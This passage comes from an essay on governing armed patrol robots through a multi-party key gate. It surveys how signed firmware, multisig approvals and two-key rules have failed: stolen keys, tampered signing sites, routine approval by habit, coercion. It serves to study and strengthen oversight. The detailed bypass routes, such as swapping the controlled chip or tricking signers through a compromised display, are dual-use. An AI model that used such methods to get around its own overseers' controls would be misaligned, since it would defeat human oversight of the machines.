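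Chips already on sale have the more ordinary parts of a gate. Nvidia says its H100 has secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation. Petrie argued in 2024 that a firmware update could add a basic licensing system to an existing chip with such features within a year. The manufacturer would have to cooperate, since it signs the firmware.

### Where signed firmware has failed

Secure boot has a long public record of failures, and most of them did not involve breaking the mathematics of signatures.

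**Signing keys.** In 2023 a ransomware gang published files it had stolen from the computer maker MSI, including private keys for signing its firmware. Some of the matching public keys were burned into machines that customers already owned, so MSI could not replace those keys. In 2010 hackers calculated the private signing key for the PlayStation 3 because Sony had reused a number that should have been random for each signature. A joint key would have made the MSI theft much harder, because no single company's files would have contained the whole key. It would not help if the chip maker still held a master key.

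**Test keys.** Engineers need keys for unfinished products, and they guard these less carefully. In 2024 security researchers found that hundreds of computer models from well-known makers had gone on sale with test keys, some labeled "DO NOT TRUST." The private half of one key was already on the internet. OpenTitan limits test keys to chips that are still in testing or have gone back for repair. That helps only if the factory moves every finished chip out of its test state, and the key holders also need to know who can put a robot's chip into the repair state. Other protections have similar switches. CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* describes a fuse that turns off rollback protection and is meant only for development and manufacturing.

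In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the first start-up code of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the chip in the Nintendo Switch. Nintendo had already sold millions of consoles and could correct the code only in new ones. The Jetson TX1, an early computer for robots, used the same chip. Because this code cannot be changed after the chip is made, the ministry cannot tamper with it, but the key holders cannot repair it either.

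Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, could find such flaws before the factory builds the code into a chip. It used to take an enormous amount of work. The small operating system kernel seL4, for example, took 20 person-years. In his 2025 talk, Dalrymple expected AI automation to greatly reduce this work and make verification easier to apply widely. The program that counts the holders' signatures is a good candidate because it is short. Dalrymple considers software without exploitable bugs clearly achievable, but he is less sure about protecting hardware from physical and electromagnetic attacks. A proof about code does not cover those attacks.

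**Debug access.** Manufacturers build chips with ways to inspect them during development. In 2023 the security company Kaspersky described spyware that bypassed an iPhone's memory protection through an undocumented hardware feature, which its researchers guessed was for testing or debugging. OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* provides for keys that allow debugging of the start-up code only on chips in development. The holders' inspectors would have to confirm that the robots' chips are no longer in that state and that the maker has no other way to access them.

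NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* says that a device sold without secure boot cannot get it later through an online update. If 500 of the ministry's robots have computers without secure boot, those computers need to be replaced, then destroyed so that nobody can reinstall them. The ministry could also get around the joint-signature requirement by installing ordinary computers in the newer robots. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues say that ensuring nobody swaps the controlled chip out of a military drone during a conflict is a very difficult problem.

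Designers can make a swap more laborious by giving the motor and trigger controllers their own signed firmware. These controllers would take commands only from a computer that proves it is running approved software. An engineer who replaced the main computer would then have a robot that could see and plan but not move until he replaced the other controllers too.

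## How can the approval fail when the cryptography holds?

A minister who cannot get past the patrol robots' locks can still try to obtain three genuine approvals. A valid joint signature proves only that someone used three of the five shares, not that three people understood the request and freely agreed to it. Much of the best evidence on how shared approval fails comes from cryptocurrency firms, which have lost well over a billion dollars this way and often publish what went wrong.

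### The routine transfer at Bybit

On February 21, 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of its wallets. The sending wallet required at least three signatures, and all of them were genuine. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the signers had handed control of the wallet to North Korean hackers, who took more than $1.4 billion.

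The hackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose website Bybit used to manage its approvals, and altered the site. When a Bybit signer was about to approve a transaction, the site displayed the expected transfer but sent a different one to the signer's device, so the hackers did not need to steal a signing key.

The signers may have had one chance to notice. According to a reconstruction by Rivas and colleagues, the signers' devices would have shown the real transaction, but as strings of characters that few people could interpret. One setting differed from an ordinary transfer, but Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction with the same setting in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to approve data they have not checked, a practice called "blind signing."

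Requiring five signatures would not have helped much, because every signer relied on the same website. The interior ministry could deceive its key holders in the same way if it ran their website. The page might describe version 7 of the firmware for 200 robots at a parade, while the holders' devices signed a permission for version 8 on all 10,000.

Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet, whose few functions a device can describe in plain words, and a separate service that checks each transaction against fixed rules. Similarly, each key holder's device should generate its on-screen text from the exact data it will sign, and reject any request that does not fit a short standard form. The holders also need independent inspectors, because a display can correctly identify version 7 without showing what that version will do.

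### Nine keys and one company

Ronin is a blockchain that the company Sky Mavis built for an online game. In 2022, withdrawals from the system that held its users' money required five of nine keys. Sky Mavis had four, and a separate organization, Axie DAO, had another.

According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), Sky Mavis was struggling with heavy traffic in November 2021, so Axie DAO let the company sign transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 hackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and used the old permission to obtain the fifth signature they needed. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar.

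At Ronin, compromising Sky Mavis was enough. If the chance of that was 5 percent, the risk was about 1,500 times as high as it would have been with nine independent keys that each had a 5 percent chance of being compromised.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen a threshold of five because some of the nine computers had trouble keeping up with the network. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight, which made another theft harder but meant that the failure of any two computers could stop withdrawals.

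The ministry's gate would have the same flaw if one IT department maintained all five holders' devices, or if a judge let a ministry clerk approve requests while she was on vacation. Inspectors should therefore check who can use each share as well as who officially holds it. Any permission to act for a holder should expire automatically.

### One officer, two keys

According to Bellovin, officers found a way for one person to turn both Minuteman launch keys, although the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* says that no single person can because the keys are 12 feet apart. The equipment could detect that two keys had turned, but not how many people had turned them.

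The two-key rule therefore worked only if the second officer was awake and watching. Blair (2015), who served on these crews, writes that officers had always slept on duty, against the rule, and that the Air Force tolerated it. The older Titan II missiles also had two keys. After visiting a preserved launch site, the computer scientist Matt Blaze wrote in *Notes from the No Lone Zone* that this safeguard "may be largely symbolic," since the keys would not have stopped an officer who was alone in the control center.

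In 1977 Strategic Air Command wanted to let Minuteman officers nap so that it could manage with fewer crews. According to an official history that Blair quotes, it removed the unlock code from the launch centers rather than making the two-key rule stricter. Crews would receive the code only with a launch order, so a lone officer who turned both keys would still lack the code needed to launch. The history also supports part of Blair's story about the eight zeros, since it confirms that crews had previously had the code with them.

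Two key holders who share an office might likewise leave their devices and PINs with the same assistant. A fingerprint reader would make this harder, but it would lock out a holder with an injured hand. Keeping the holders in separate buildings would also help, since nobody could casually pick up a colleague's device.

### Approval by habit

Even an honest holder at her own desk may stop reading the requests. The best experimental evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which can ask its user for approval before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests.

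That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. So Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a programming task and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a judge with a key would have. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

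Judges who review search warrants are closer to the ministry's key holders. *Unwarranted Warrants?* analyzed 33,465 electronic warrant applications in Utah from 2017 to 2020. Judges approved 93 percent at the first attempt and more than 98 percent eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) describes the correlation between an application's length and its reading time as extremely weak. The researchers concluded that judges did not fully read at least half of the warrants they approved.

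Members of Utah's judiciary dispute the findings, according to KSL NewsRadio (2026). A high approval rate could also mean the police rarely submit weak applications. The reading times are harder to explain away, although judges see many applications with similar wording.

A quorum can make the effect of inattention worse. Suppose each of the ministry's five holders independently notices an improper request 13.6 percent of the time and otherwise approves it. Blocking the request takes three refusals, which happens only 2 percent of the time, whereas a single holder would block it 13.6 percent of the time.

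But there is a 52 percent chance that at least one of the five holders notices. The ministry should therefore have to send every request to all five at once, and any of them should be able to pause it and tell the others why. This would also stop the ministry from asking the three most agreeable holders first. In Utah, some judges were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to approve warrants than colleagues in the same district.

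Asking the key holders less often probably also helps. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents and 3 percent of individual commands. Plans may simply need more changes, but they also give people more to think about. They might pay more attention to one deployment plan a week than to dozens of separate requests.

Designers can also test the holders with fake requests that unlock nothing even if all five approve. The holders would learn how often they miss an improper request. But they might start to assume that any strange request is a test, so they need to treat every request as real.

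### Arrests, threats and dismissals

In May 2023 Chinese police arrested the chief executive of Multichain, a service that moved cryptocurrency between blockchains. Its wallets used multiparty computation, so in principle several people had to take part in signing. But The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reports that the servers ran under the chief executive's personal account. After his arrest, the people who normally signed lost access.

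DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations after CEO and sister arrested* reports that police arrested the CEO and took his computers, phones and hardware wallets. In July someone moved $125 million out of Multichain's wallets, and the company could not establish who. The CEO's sister then moved another $220 million to wallets she controlled, and the police detained her too. A security researcher told DL News that audits of such systems should examine which legal entities hold the keys and how easily someone could seize them by force, as well as the code.

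A minister who wants to use the robots needs three of the five holders to cooperate, and he can threaten them one at a time. If he controls who is appointed, he may not need threats. Wiese describes a screening program for American missile crews that removes people who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered. That suits a force meant to carry out the president's orders, but a minister who screened key holders this way would end up with five who always agreed. The holders should therefore serve fixed terms, and the minister should have no more power to dismiss or reassign them than to reshare the key.

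Keeping the holders' names secret makes them harder to threaten. But then citizens cannot see if the minister replaces a judge with his cousin, and the minister's own security service may know the names anyway. One compromise is to publish the names but use a threshold signature that conceals which three holders approved each request. That protects the holders who refused, but also a careless holder who approved something she should not have.

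A duress code is a second PIN that a holder can enter when someone is forcing her to approve. Her device should then send the correct result and silently warn the other four holders. If it sent a wrong result, the minister would notice at once, because each result in threshold decryption comes with a proof that it is correct. Three of the four holders warned would have to refuse, since the minister needs only two more approvals. The warning may not get out if he controls the network, and it cannot help if he has already arrested the others.

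Some holders could live abroad, where the minister can't easily arrest them. In a three-of-five gate, it takes three holders abroad to block him by themselves, but those three could also release the key without anyone in the country. A four-of-five gate avoids this, because two holders abroad could block a request but not approve one. A foreign government might still pressure holders abroad, and an invader might cut their connection when the country most needed its robots. The minister could also threaten their relatives at home.

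Holders should be able to refuse without giving a reason. If they had to explain themselves, the minister could dispute the explanation in court or have a law passed that made certain refusals illegal. A gate already counts silence as a refusal, so a frightened holder can simply not answer. But a corrupt or partisan holder can do the same for years without anyone being able to prove misconduct. Colleagues also learn nothing from an unexplained refusal, so holders should be free, but not required, to share their concerns with one another.

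### Time to change one's mind

On April 1, 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a cryptocurrency exchange where any two of five council members could approve major changes. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026) describes how North Korean agents had posed as a trading firm since the previous fall. They attended conferences, helped fix minor problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. They then tricked two council members into signing transactions that transferred control of the exchange.

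Transactions on this network normally expire after about 90 seconds, but these used a feature that kept them valid indefinitely, so the thieves could collect the signatures and wait. Drift also had no delay between approval and execution, so once the thieves acted, they emptied its accounts within minutes.

Crowell & Moring recommends a delay of 24 to 72 hours before major changes take effect. In the ministry's gate, a day's delay would give a holder time to realize that someone had tricked her, or to escape from someone who had threatened her, and withdraw her approval. For decryption, the delay has to come before the holders release their partial results, because nobody can take back a data key. The main drawback is that the ministry could not use robots that needed a new approval to respond to an emergency. A minister could also defeat the delay by keeping the holders locked up for the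 whole day.

A delay is dangerous if it replaces approval. A Minuteman launch normally takes votes from two crews, but *Mad Fiction* (Blair, 2014) describes an exception in which a single crew's vote takes effect after at least 30 minutes unless another surviving crew vetoes it. The crew would still need the unlock code from outside. This lets the missiles launch after an attack has destroyed the other crews, but in the ministry's gate it would give the minister a reason to arrest anyone who might object.

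A public log would let people object to an approval during the waiting time. Each approval would go into a record that the court, parliament and newspapers could read, and the robots would reject any permission not in it. The log works only for signatures, since three holders can send a data key to the ministry privately. It could also reveal the robots' locations to criminals or an invading army. For a sensitive approval, the holders could publish only a hash at first and the full text a week later. This would prove that nobody had changed the text, but the public would see it too late to object.

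Somebody also has to read the log. The Ronin theft was visible on a public blockchain, but Sky Mavis discovered it only six days later, when a user complained that he could not withdraw his money. BlockSec (2026) found that the Drift thieves had spent weeks preparing on a public blockchain before they attacked.

### What an approval should name

Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* compares the Drift approvals to a signed "blank cheque." A request to "activate the patrol fleet" would be equally open-ended, because it doesn't specify which robots the ministry may use or when they must stop.

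Nuclear unlock codes can be more specific. According to War on the Rocks, the codes for a limited strike let crews fire only certain missiles at certain targets.

An approval for the patrol robots should name at least five things. Hardware can enforce some of them better than others:

| What it names | Example | How a robot can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The hash of version 7 | Compare the hash when it starts |
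| Number of machines | 200 listed serial numbers | Look for its own number on the list |
| Place | One district around a parade | Check its position, if the ministry cannot fake the signal |
| Period | June 10, from 8 a.m. to midnight | Check a clock that the ministry cannot set back |
| Task | Guide visitors, with the trigger mechanism locked | Keep the trigger locked, though it cannot reliably judge whether it is "guiding visitors" |

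The approval has to list serial numbers because a robot cannot detect how many others are running. If the approval specified only "200 robots," each of the 10,000 could accept it and start.

Precise wording is useful even where the hardware can't enforce it, because a court can later compare what the ministry did with what the holders approved. The Utah study found that judges had approved some warrants too vague to be constitutional. The holders should reject a task as vague as "maintain order," which could cover both directing traffic and shooting at a crowd.

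### After the machine starts

A key that only starts a machine cannot limit what the machine does next. Once a robot has the data key, it can decrypt the weights and run the model on whatever its cameras record. The same weights work at a parade and at a demonstration, and the ministry can send the robot from one to the other without decrypting the weights again.

Wiese quotes an officer who compares unlocking a missile to cocking a pistol. An unlocked missile does one thing, at a target that someone has already chosen. But if 200 robots each make one decision a second from 8 a.m. to midnight, a single approval covers 11.5 million decisions.

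Human officers can also go beyond what a judge had in mind. In February 2022, a Minneapolis SWAT team entered an apartment under a search warrant that did not name Amir Locke, who was staying there. He emerged from under a blanket with a gun, and an officer shot and killed him less than ten seconds after the team entered. The judge had approved the search but could not supervise how the officers carried it out.

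Designers can keep some control after the robots start by putting a separate lock on the most dangerous parts. The holders might approve a patrol with the trigger mechanism switched off and require a second approval, for a named street and hour, to switch it on. The trigger's controller would have to check that approval itself, because the ministry might alter the main computer. But the controller can't determine whether the person in front of the weapon is a threat, and a trigger lock does not stop a heavy robot from injuring people without a gun.

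The holders can also demand each day's recordings from the robots before approving the next day's use. Sealed chips could sign the recordings so that the ministry could not edit them unnoticed. But 200 robots would produce 3,200 hours of video a day, far more than five people can watch. The holders would have to check a sample, and they should choose it themselves.
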